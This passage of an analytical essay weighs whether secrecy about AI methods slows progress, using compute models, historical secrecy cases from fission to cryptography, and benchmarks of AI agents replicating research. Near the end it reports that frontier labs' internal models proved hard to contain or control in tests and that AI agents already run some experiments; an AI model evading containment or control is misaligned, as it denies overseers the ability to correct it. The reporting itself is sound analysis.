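We can compare this argument with how far behind Chinese models actually are. If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor *g* each year, then a developer with *R* times less compute and equally good methods should be behind by this many months:

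$$t=12\,\frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

If only methods improve, *g* is 6 and a tenfold shortage of compute means a lag of about 15 months. If training compute also grows fourfold each year, *g* is 24 and the lag is about nine months. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, so the shortage of chips is enough to explain the entire lag without any missing secrets.

If secrets were the main thing holding followers back, we would expect developers with so few chips to be much further behind than they are. This doesn't prove that the secrets are worthless, because distillation and training for the tests may have shortened the lag by several months while missing know-how lengthened it by a similar amount.

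### Can more researchers replace experiments?

A developer that is cut off from others' discoveries has to make its own, which takes both researchers and compute for experiments. One simple model of this comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to study Anthropic:

$$\text{software progress}\propto L^{0.55}K^{0.45}$$

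*L* is research labour, from people or AI, and *K* is the compute available for research. Doubling both doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. A lab that lost 90% of its research compute would progress at about a third of its former speed. To recover, it would need 6.6 times as many equally good researchers, which few labs could find.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic recently improved its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the tests. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Tadepalli replies that a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. After allowing for this,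 he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. In his account, research compute drives much of the progress even when training compute doesn't increase.

Greenblatt's equation fixes in advance how well researchers can stand in for compute. Economists use a more general one that leaves this open:

$$\text{software progress}\propto\left(aL^{\rho}+(1-a)K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

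The number *a* sets the relative weight of labour, and *σ* measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. They are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Greenblatt's model is the case where *σ* equals 1.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate *σ* using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at whether labs bought much more compute per researcher when compute became cheaper relative to salaries, as they would if the two were good substitutes. Their first estimate of *σ* was well above 1. For the second, they measured research compute by the number of near-frontier-scale experiments a lab could run. That number grows slowly because frontier models keep getting bigger, and the resulting estimate was close to zero.

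Which of the two versions is right depends on whether small experiments are good enough. They usually are for an improvement that works equally well at every size, so a team with clever people and few chips could rediscover it. To find an improvement like the Transformer, whose advantage appears at scale, researchers would need larger runs, and extra staff could not substitute for those runs. Whitfill and Wu had data from only four labs over about ten years, so they couldn't show which kind of experiment matters more.

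If large experiments are essential, a secret is most valuable when it contains the results of experiments that a rival can't afford. Someone who learns which architecture performed best, for example, doesn't have to run the experiments that compared them, including all the ones that failed. Rich labs need the secret less because they can repeat the work themselves, but a developer with few chips might have no other way to get the results.

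## What did secrecy do to the pace of earlier sciences?

AI companies have kept their methods secret for only a few years, too short a time to show what prolonged secrecy does to a field. Physicists, codebreakers and patent offices kept secrets for much longer, and many of their records are now public. But historians can study only the secrets that came out, so these cases may make secrecy look less durable than it is.

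### The fission papers of 1939

A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split, a process called fission. If each split releases enough neutrons to split other nuclei, a chain reaction follows. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, and in early 1939 he tried to persuade scientists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on them. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs this effort from their letters and telegrams.

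On 2 February Szilard warned Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might soon send a cable proposing secrecy. No cable had come by mid-March, when Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University in New York, had just found the same thing.

At the end of March, Szilard's circle formally proposed that scientists keep sending papers to journals, to prove who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Leading British physicists and several American laboratories agreed, but the French refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and they needed credit for their discoveries to raise money. They had also read a mistaken news report that Americans had already published the main result. On 22 April the French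 published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons.

Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, which started official research. Publication sped up the rivals in this case, but silence might not have held them back for long, since two groups had made the first discovery within weeks of each other. Weart also records that between June 1939 and February 1940, scientists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out that a nuclear reactor was possible. None published this conclusion, though they all had the published neutron results to start from.

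Secrecy about fission research took hold in Europe when war began in September 1939. In the United States it came in June 1940, when the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee kept sensitive papers out of print but passed them to a limited number of researchers. The government played no part in this.

In a May 1940 paper, one of those Szilard had already helped to stop, Louis Turner predicted that a reactor would produce a new element able to undergo fission. That element, now called plutonium, turned out to be the easiest route to an atomic bomb, though Turner hadn't realised this. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step in producing it, without seeing why the step mattered. In July Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the German army that a reactor could make a new explosive, although he had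 the wrong element in mind. So the Germans had the central idea of Turner's paper about two months after he wrote it.

### The graphite measurement

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, which made graphite a promising choice. Fermi wanted to publish the result and lost his temper when Szilard objected, but a senior colleague at Columbia asked him to keep it secret.

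In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Germany turned to heavy water, a rare form of water, and never obtained enough. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure for graphite's neutron absorption might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute the idea that a German blunder made this secret so valuable. Both countries measured how far neutrons travelled through graphite and then calculated its absorption:

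$$\sigma_a=\frac{1}{3N^{2}\sigma_s L^{2}}$$

Here *L* is the distance (the diffusion length), *N* is the number of atoms per unit volume, and *σ<sub>s</sub>* measures how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Both sides used a value of *σ<sub>s</sub>* that was about a fifth too low, which made their absorption figures too high. Park and colleagues corrected those figures.

| Material | Absorption (thousandths of a barn) | Impurities, as parts per million of boron |
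|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, Germany | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGX graphite, United States | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer graphite, United States | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT graphite, United States | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | 0 |

Boron absorbs neutrons more than a hundred times as strongly as the other common impurities, and the heat treatment of the time couldn't remove it. The two best American graphites were made from an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Siemens had used American coke too, but its imports stopped in January 1940. Bothe was therefore right that the graphite he tested was unsuitable, but he misunderstood why.

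German physicists also had most of the clues. Werner Heisenberg predicted in 1939 that pure carbon would absorb very few neutrons, and Wilhelm Hanle found boron in the Siemens graphite several months after Bothe's test. EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program* reports that Fermi's tests in January 1941 were just as discouraging, and that the Americans found the Pennsylvania coke only later that year.

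The Germans might still have looked for purer graphite if they had seen Fermi's figure. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that the company could have supplied a small amount in 1940. But a reactor needs tonnes of it, and publishing the figure would not have given Germany the coke to make it. The German army also gave up the project in early 1942 to concentrate on weapons it could use sooner. Secrecy probably delayed Germany much less than is usually claimed.

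### What the silence revealed

Some Soviet scientists wanted a bomb early on. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, asked for a military programme despite strong criticism from leading scientists in Moscow. Censorship hid the details of American research, but Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist serving in the armed forces, noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission. He concluded that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin in 1942. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after their spies had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project.

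Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a pressing question after the Second World War, which was how long the American monopoly on the atomic bomb would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, guessed that the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build one, partly because he thought it lacked uranium. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

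That bomb copied the American design that Klaus Fuchs had passed on, so it doesn't show how long the Soviet Union would have needed without spies. In 1951 Soviet scientists tested a lighter, more powerful bomb of their own design. The historian David Holloway thought they could have built a first bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which would mean spying saved about two or three years. Other estimates are closer to one or two years.

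The Soviet Union had plenty of knowledge of its own but was short of uranium. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes a RAND study, based largely on Soviet journals in the Library of Congress, which found that Soviet atomic research began at about the same time as American research. The reactor that made plutonium for the first Soviet bomb started only in 1948, after a long search for enough ore, and even a complete set of American drawings couldn't have sped up the mining.

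Secrecy therefore delayed the Soviet Union by a few years at most, and there is little sign that it slowed the Americans. Breit's committee circulated papers among the people who needed them, and the wartime project had money and materials that no university could have matched.

### Two secrets in cryptography

Cryptography provides a cleaner comparison, because its researchers needed no uranium. One of its big secrets lasted about four years and another about fifteen.

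In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes only their product *n*. The sender then turns a message *m* (written as a number) into

$$c=m^{n}\bmod n$$

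which is the remainder after dividing *m<sup>n</sup>* by *n*. Anyone can do this calculation, but reversing it is easy only for someone who knows *p* and *q*.

GCHQ told the public about this work in 1997, two decades after its ideas had become common knowledge. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in the United States in 1976, and three researchers at MIT found a more general version of Cocks's method in 1977.

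The longer secret was differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, Δ*X*, and looks for a difference Δ*Y* that turns up in the encrypted versions unusually often. For a good cipher that works on blocks of *b* bits, each possible Δ*Y* should be about equally likely. The attack needs one for which

$$P(\Delta Y\mid\Delta X)\gg 2^{-b}$$

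IBM's researchers knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, when they were designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, and they made the cipher resistant to it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which already knew the technique, asked them to keep it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it in Israel in the late 1980s and published it in 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed IBM's earlier discovery in 1994.

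Demand probably explains much of the difference. In the 1970s, banks and other companies were starting to connect their computers, and strangers on a network can't easily meet to agree on a key. Diffie and Hellman were looking for a solution, and so was Ralph Merkle, a Berkeley student who had independently made a similar discovery. Far fewer people outside government studied how to break modern ciphers, and there was less money in it.

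The finished cipher also revealed little about the technique. Outsiders could see that IBM had chosen the cipher's tables of numbers with unusual care, but they could not tell why, and some suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness. The technique became public after academic cryptography had grown into an established field.

Both secrets slowed public research. If GCHQ had published Cocks's method in 1973, everyone could have used it four years sooner. Instead, the agency made little use of it, and American academics and companies built an industry on the idea. Secrecy about differential attacks preserved the NSA's advantage, while designers elsewhere kept making ciphers with a flaw they didn't know to look for. FEAL, which a Japanese company published in 1987, was very weak against these attacks.

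### Scientists cut off by the First World War

These cases are few, and interpreting each one requires guessing what would otherwise have happened. Economists have used two larger episodes to measure the effect of lost knowledge on thousands of researchers or inventions.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied the split from 1914 between scientists in the Allied countries and those in the Central Powers, which included Germany. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott that kept Germans out of many conferences until 1926. The exchange of journals also suffered badly. Library stamps at Harvard show that a German chemistry journal that used to arrive 26 days after publication took about 500 days in 1917 and still took about 100 in the early 1920s.

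Some fields depended on enemy research much more than others. Before the war, American biochemists relied heavily on German work, while American biologists relied mostly on work from home. The researchers followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 and compared such groups. In simplified form, their equation was

$$Y_{it}=\beta\,(R_i\times\text{Post}_t)+\alpha_i+\gamma_t+\varepsilon_{it}$$

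*Y<sub>it</sub>* is the number of papers scientist *i* published in year *t*, and *R<sub>i</sub>* is the share of pre-war citations in that scientist's field and country that went to leading research from the other side. *Post* is 1 after 1914 and 0 before. The terms *α<sub>i</sub>* and *γ<sub>t</sub>* account for lasting differences between scientists and for changes that affected everyone in a given year. The full version also controls for other factors, including reliance on research from friendly countries.

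American biochemists published 33% fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had kept pace with American biologists'. Italian physicists, who relied even more on enemy research, published 55% fewer than they would have if they had kept pace with a field that drew only on leading research from home. Losing the best work did the most damage. The estimated effect of relying on the top 1% of papers was more than twice that of relying on the top 3%. In the fields that relied most on enemy research, a scientist's small chance of writing a paper that would lead to a Nobel Prize nomination fell roughly to zero.

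War disrupts science in many other ways, so Iaria and colleagues checked whether several of them could explain the results. The results held when they left out chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas, and when they looked only at the United States, where there was no fighting. Scientists also went on citing the other side's pre-war papers as usual, which suggests that they didn't know about the newer ones rather than that they refused to cite them.

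But the study compares one group of scientists with another, so it doesn't measure how much research slowed worldwide. If good students chose biology instead of biochemistry, for example, some of the loss in one field would appear as a gain in the other. The affected scientists also hadn't caught up by 1930, several years after journals began arriving on time again. Either a long interruption does lasting harm, or something besides access to journals was holding them back. Lost personal contact might be part of the reason, since the boycott also shut scientists out of conferences.

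### Patents under secrecy orders

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep about 11,200 patent applications secret, roughly one in 25. The orders covered radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, among other fields. Inventors could not talk about their work, and they also lost legal protection because the office could not grant the patents. The office lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945.

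Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that date to estimate the effect on later inventions. An invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one from the middle of 1945 for only a few months. Simply comparing secret inventions with public ones would be misleading, because officials picked the more important ones. Gross therefore measured the gap between secret and public patents of the same type and year, and looked at how it changed from 1940 to 1945:

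$$\Delta=(S_{1945}-P_{1945})-(S_{1940}-P_{1940})$$

*S* and *P* are the shares of secret and public patents that later patents cited. If long secrecy discourages follow-up work, Δ should be positive.

For companies and inventors outside the government's war research programme, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, after allowing for these differences. The gap showed up in citations from patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-up inventions, after which research recovered.

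Secrecy made no detectable difference for contractors in the government programme. This may be because they could ask permission to share a secret invention with suppliers and others they trusted.

Companies that received many secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected areas, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small companies and those without government contracts. Gross can't be sure that the companies stopped inventing, since some may have kept their inventions to themselves, but small companies were the least likely to do this.

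The orders did keep the information secret. New technical words from the titles of secret patents did not become noticeably more common in books until 1945. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the chemical company Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 product catalogues, compared with about a tenth of those from other patents.

Patents listed their citations only from 1947, so Gross couldn't see follow-up work from the war itself. The orders also took away patent rights, which is probably part of why companies pulled back. But an AI lab that chooses to keep a method secret can still use it and sell products made with it.

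### Which secrets last?

The number of groups able to make a discovery matters a great deal. Suppose that *n* groups are working independently on a problem and that each would need *τ* years on average to solve it, with an equal chance of success at any moment. The average wait until one of them succeeds is

$$T=\frac{\tau}{n}$$

If one group would take 15 years, 20 groups would take nine months. Real groups differ in ability and often share the same blind spots, so the wait could be much longer. The fission case also shows that two groups can be enough when a recent discovery has led both to the same question.

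The table compares the main cases with a typical new method for training AI models.

| Secret | Time until others had it | Able groups | Commercial demand | Visible to outsiders | Scarce materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons from fission | Weeks | At least two | Some | No | Few |
| Atomic bomb | Four years, with spies | A few countries | None | Yes, from 1945 | Uranium and plutonium |
| Public-key cryptography | Four to six years | Few, but growing | Strong | No | None |
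| Differential cryptanalysis | About 15 years | Very few | Weak | Barely | None |
| New AI training method | Often months | About 20 companies | Very strong | Usually, once on sale | Advanced chips |

AI research has almost none of the conditions that kept differential cryptanalysis secret. About 20 companies train competitive models, they stand to make a lot of money from any improvement, and they can see what is possible from a competitor's new product. After OpenAI released a reasoning model, its rivals released their own within months. GCHQ and the NSA could expect staff to keep secrets for an entire career, while AI researchers in California can join a competitor the next day.

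Chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, because they limit who can use a secret even after it gets out. They could also make some secrets last longer. If a method shows its value only in very large training runs, perhaps three or four companies could discover it, and *n* would be much smaller than 20. If its inventor used it only on models it didn't release, competitors would have no product to learn from. Such a method could stay secret for years, although someone might notice that the lab's researchers had suddenly gone silent and guess why, as Flyorov did.

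## Does AI that does research make skilled people less necessary?

AI developers now hand part of their research to the models they build, an option wartime physicists and codebreakers did not have. This could make skilled people less scarce in two ways. A model can do work that would otherwise require engineers and researchers. It can also teach newcomers things they could previously learn only from experienced colleagues.

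Experts disagree about how far AI will automate AI research, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a summary of an expert workshop by Toner, Beers and colleagues. Some see AI's growing role in the research as a sign that full automation is coming and could make progress much faster. Others see it as an ordinary extension of the software tools researchers already use.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

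By October 2026, AI was writing more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes made with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute.

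A rule from computing called Amdahl's law helps explain how AI can write most of the code without speeding up the research much. If a step takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes *S* times as fast:

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

For example, in 2025 Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve made a key part of Gemini's software 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only about 1% (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The formula implies that this part took up only about 5% of the training time.

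The same applies to research as a whole. If writing code takes 30% of the time between having an idea and knowing whether it works, and AI makes the coding five times as fast, the whole process becomes only about 1.3 times as fast. Researchers still have to choose the experiments and wait for the chips to run them. Ordinary software companies have seen something similar. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 firms, in which coding agents greatly increased the amount of code developers wrote but not the amount of software the firms released.

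On 29 November the Financial Times published an interview with Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, that seemed to contradict the safety report. It described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks. Faisal points out that the interview never quotes Kavukcuoglu using the words "recursive self-improvement" and gives no figure for its effect. AI's help could also be a major factor without making progress faster. If improvements get harder to find each year, a lab needs more help just to keep its old pace. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google's internal index of capabilities had been rising at a steady rate, which fits this explanation.

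Part of the conflict remains, because Google credited the above-trend score of its Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But its figures on code ran only to September, and by 18 November it had released three more Gemini 4 models, to which AI may have contributed more. Kavukcuoglu has a reason to emphasise AI's contribution, since Google's parent company plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year and investors want to see results. The safety report may understate that contribution, because a finding that AI was rapidly improving itself would probably lead to demands for stricter safeguards.

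Kavukcuoglu gave a more specific account on Google DeepMind's podcast earlier in November. AI agents already control some of the compute for developing the next Gemini models and use it to run experiments, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). Google hasn't disclosed how much of the compute they control. Kavukcuoglu said the lab was still far from having AI develop successive generations of models without people.

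AI may be helping Anthropic more than it is helping Google. METR tentatively credited AI with most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, though Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. But METR and Google measured progress in different ways, which could also explain the apparent difference between the labs.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in November. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the contributors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. Previously, the contributor with the shortest forecast had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab.

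Google's finding is compatible with this forecast because, under Amdahl's law, a lab could see small gains for years and then a sudden acceleration once AI took over the last few steps of the research process. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, automating half of the process would only double the pace. Automating 90% would make it ten times as fast, and automating 99% would make it a hundred times as fast. But one of those last steps is waiting for experiments, which AI can shorten only by finding ways to learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how well AI can choose experiments and how much compute labs have to run them.

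So far, labs that use AI heavily haven't needed fewer people. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, even as it delegated more work to Claude, though much of that growth was in sales and other jobs outside research. Still, when AI makes it easier to write and test code, a lab can try many more ideas, and people who can tell which ideas deserve a large experiment become more valuable. Newcomers may have more trouble learning if AI takes over the simple tasks people used to practice on.

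### Can AI agents repeat published research?

A developer trying to catch up has to repeat what others have done, and researchers have built several tests of whether AI can do this.

The easiest kind of test gives the agent the original code. In *CORE-Bench* (2024), Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University gave agents the code and data behind published papers and asked them to get the code running and answer questions about the results. The best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. By December 2025, after the researchers had corrected some grading errors, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 95%, and they declared the test solved. An agent can therefore usually repeat a small study if the code is public.

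OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is harder because the agent has to write all the code from the paper. It uses 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference. The researchers who wrote each paper helped to break it down into a detailed checklist, and the checklists have 8,316 items in total. When the test was published in April 2025, the best agent scored 21%. On three of the papers, people with or studying for PhDs in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1. The model was ahead at first, but the people overtook it after about a day.

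Agents soon did much better on at least part of this work. In late 2025, DeepCode, a system from the University of Hong Kong, scored 73.5% on a simpler version of the test that grades the code without running it. On the three papers that people had also tried, it scored slightly higher than they did.

A third test asks agents to repeat improvements in training itself. In an online contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. They cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. The contest also produced Muon, which some developers now use in much larger models. Zhao, Magka and colleagues turned 19 of the records into tasks in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025). The agent starts with the code for one record and tries to match the next. Its score is the fraction of the improvement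 that it recovers:

$$\text{score}=\frac{t_i-t'}{t_i-t_{i+1}}$$

Here *t<sub>i</sub>* is the training time of the record the agent starts from, *t<sub>i+1</sub>* is that of the next record, and *t′* is the time the agent achieves. If the record fell from ten minutes to eight and the agent gets to nine, it scores one half.

Without hints, even the best agents recovered less than a fifth of the improvement. With a description of what the volunteers had changed, the best recovered somewhat under half. The difference gives a rough idea of how much a secret helps an AI doing research. Knowing what to change helped the agents a great deal, but they often still couldn't make the changes work.

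These agents used models from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now. Anthropic has given successive models a similar task of speeding up a program that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Opus 4.5 made it more than 16 times as fast in November. Anthropic estimated that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

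All these tests leave out much of what makes experienced people scarce. Someone else has chosen the problem, and the agent knows a solution exists. DeepMind and Google didn't know a solution existed before GPT-3. The speedrun volunteers also tried many ideas that failed, which the agents didn't have to rule out.

The tests are also small and quick. An agent that trains a model in a few minutes can try many changes and use the score to check right away whether each one helped. It never has to decide whether a result from a small model will hold in a run that costs millions of dollars, or how far back to restart such a run when the loss jumps. Agents may be able to do some of this already, but a high score on these tests isn't evidence that they can.

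### AI as a teacher

A new team could also use AI to acquire the skill itself. The best direct evidence comes from mathematics tutoring. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o examples of how expert and novice tutors had responded to schoolchildren's mistakes, and the model wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow. The researchers then asked 456 people who had never tutored mathematics to respond to similar mistakes. Some first received one of the model's sets of steps, some received a framework that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors, and some received no guidance.

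People who received steps based on the experts' responses came closer to the experts' standard than people who received the framework from the interviews. GPT-4o also graded the responses, so the grades might have favoured its own advice, though experienced tutors checked a sample of them. The model had apparently picked up something that the experts did but hadn't managed to explain, as Polanyi would have predicted. This was mainly how they spoke to the children, which may be easier to infer from examples than how to run a large experiment.

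The model also needed records of the experts at work. A model trained on every paper about the TEA laser still wouldn't have produced the advice to keep the wire to the top electrode short, because nobody had written that down. AI researchers leave far more complete records of their work, including code changes, messages and sessions with coding agents. A few of these records are public, such as Meta's log of training OPT-175B, and a newcomer can already ask a model what engineers did when a run like that went wrong. But the most instructive records of frontier training are inside the frontier labs.

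A lab could train a model on its own records and give every new employee something like an experienced colleague. This would make the lab less dependent on the people who have the skill. But if the lab sold the model to the public, it might pass some of that skill to its rivals, so it would have a reason to keep the model for its own staff.

### When the scarce asset is a model

Labs may soon keep their best models to themselves. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on 24 November that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models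 internal.

OpenAI said in response that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

The employees' reason for holding these models back is safety, but rivals would still lose access to them. If the best AI research assistant is available only inside one company, people there can do things that equally skilled people elsewhere can't. A rival that hired one of that company's employees would get the person's knowledge and judgement but not the assistant.

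How much of a lead this gives depends on how much better the internal model is. In Greenblatt's model of software progress, research labour has an exponent of 0.55. Suppose two labs have the same compute for research, but one has an internal model that gives it *A* times as much effective research labour as the other gets from public models. If it keeps that advantage for *h* months, it gains a lead equal to this many months of its rival's progress:

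$$\Delta=h\,(A^{0.55}-1)$$

If the internal model doubles the lab's research labour for six months, the lead grows by a little under three months. If it increases that labour tenfold, the lead grows by about 15 months. The exponent is an assumption, and the formula leaves out the possibility that the lab uses its model to build a better one. But the formula suggests that withholding a slightly better model matters little, while withholding one that can replace most researchers could matter more than withholding any training secret discussed so far.

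A model is also easier to guard than people's knowledge, because a company can keep its parameters on a few secure servers. Staff can use the model every day without being able to take it with them when they leave. But a successful theft would do more damage, because a thief with enough chips could run many copies of the model to do research.

Open-weight models make this kind of hoarding less effective. They trail the best public closed models by only about four months on average, so developers anywhere can get similar help with their research soon after a closed model goes on sale, and no American company can withdraw that help. If a lab used a model internally for six months before selling it, others might get an open equivalent about ten months after the lab's researchers started using the original.

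Open models may be less useful for research than that average suggests. In AISI's tests, they appeared to be further behind on long tasks, which make up most of research. Their users also need chips to run them. A lab with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many copies of the same model, and each copy will need more chips for its experiments. As AI takes over more of the work, developers can increasingly buy compute instead of hiring researchers, so a shortage of skilled people would matter less and a shortage of chips would matter more.

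## Would withholding knowledge slow AI development or only change who leads it?

Two simple models help answer this. One shows how long a follower must wait to learn a secret, and the other shows how much progress at the frontier slows when labs find fewer new methods. The numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts.

### How long a follower has to wait

A developer can learn a rival's method by reading about it, through a leak, by hiring somebody who knows it, by copying the rival's product, or by rediscovering it. It then needs time to build a model that uses the method. If route *i* takes *t<sub>i</sub>* months and building takes *b* months, the follower's delay is

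$$D=\min(t_1,t_2,\dots,t_n)+b$$

Suppose a lab's rivals could read about its new method after 6 months, learn it from a leak or a new recruit after 9, learn enough from the finished product after 10, or find it themselves after 12. They would then need another 3 months to build their own version.

| Routes the lab closes | Fastest route left | Rivals' delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Publication | 9 months |
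| Leaks and hiring | Publication | 9 months |
| Publication | Leaks and hiring | 12 months |
| Publication, leaks and hiring | The product | 13 months |
| All of these and the product | Rediscovery | 15 months |

Closing one route by which knowledge reaches rivals delays them only if that route was the fastest. A lab that guards its staff closely but still publishes gains no time. Even total secrecy adds only six months in this case, because rivals can still find the method themselves, and the lab has to give up its sales to gain the last two of those months.

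In practice the routes affect one another. Releasing a product, as OpenAI did with o1, shows rivals that an approach works even if they can't see how. Keeping the product in-house might therefore also delay rediscovery to well beyond 12 months.

The times are also uncertain. If each route could succeed at any moment, with an average wait of *τ<sub>i</sub>* months, the average wait for the first success is

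$$\bar t=\frac{1}{1/\tau_1+1/\tau_2+\dots+1/\tau_n}$$

If the three routes other than publication took 9, 10 and 12 months on average, rivals would wait only 3.4 months on average, because they need just one route to work early. Closing one of these routes, leaks and hiring, would raise the average wait to 5.5 months. So when nobody knows which route will be fastest, closing any of them delays rivals a little.

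None of this affects when the leader builds its next model.

### How much the frontier would slow

Effective compute is compute multiplied by efficiency, so the logarithms of their growth rates add up. Suppose compute grows *c*-fold and efficiency *a*-fold each year, and secrecy removes a fraction *φ* of the progress in efficiency. An advance that used to take 12 months then takes

$$T=12\times\frac{\ln c+\ln a}{\ln c+(1-\varphi)\ln a}$$

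| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | A quarter of efficiency progress lost | Half lost | All lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 13 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| 5-fold | 6-fold | 14 months | 16 months | 25 months |
| 2.5-fold | 6-fold | 14 months | 18 months | 35 months |

The efficiency growth rates of threefold and sixfold a year are close to the older and newer estimates of how fast methods improve. The compute growth rates are assumptions. Fivefold is fast, while 2.5-fold is nearer to what the estimates for GPT-4 and Anthropic's Fable 5 imply. Effective compute grows 15-fold a year in both the top and bottom rows, but secrecy slows growth more in the bottom row because more of that growth comes from better methods.

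The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that secrecy removes the same share of progress every year, and that labs don't react. Labs would probably buy more chips in response. But to make up for losing half of a threefold yearly gain, they would have to increase compute about 8.7-fold a year instead of fivefold, and few labs could get enough chips and electricity for that.

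The formula could also understate the delay. Methods build on earlier methods, so a lab that never hears of one important idea also misses the ideas that would have followed from it. Gross found that fewer inventions followed from wartime patents that were kept secret.

Secrecy causes more delay the longer it lasts. If it removed half of the progress in the top row, three years' worth of advances would take nine months longer. But if AI able to replace the best researchers arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, secrecy that starts now would have only about a year to slow progress. Even if it halved progress in methods, it would delay that AI by perhaps three to six months.

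### One lab, every lab or a government

Whether secrecy could really halve that progress depends on how much labs learn from each other. Suppose *N* equally good labs each have a probability *p* of finding a particular improvement on their own within a year. If they share their results, each ends up with the improvement with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If they don't, the probability is only *p*. Secrecy therefore costs each lab this fraction of its progress:

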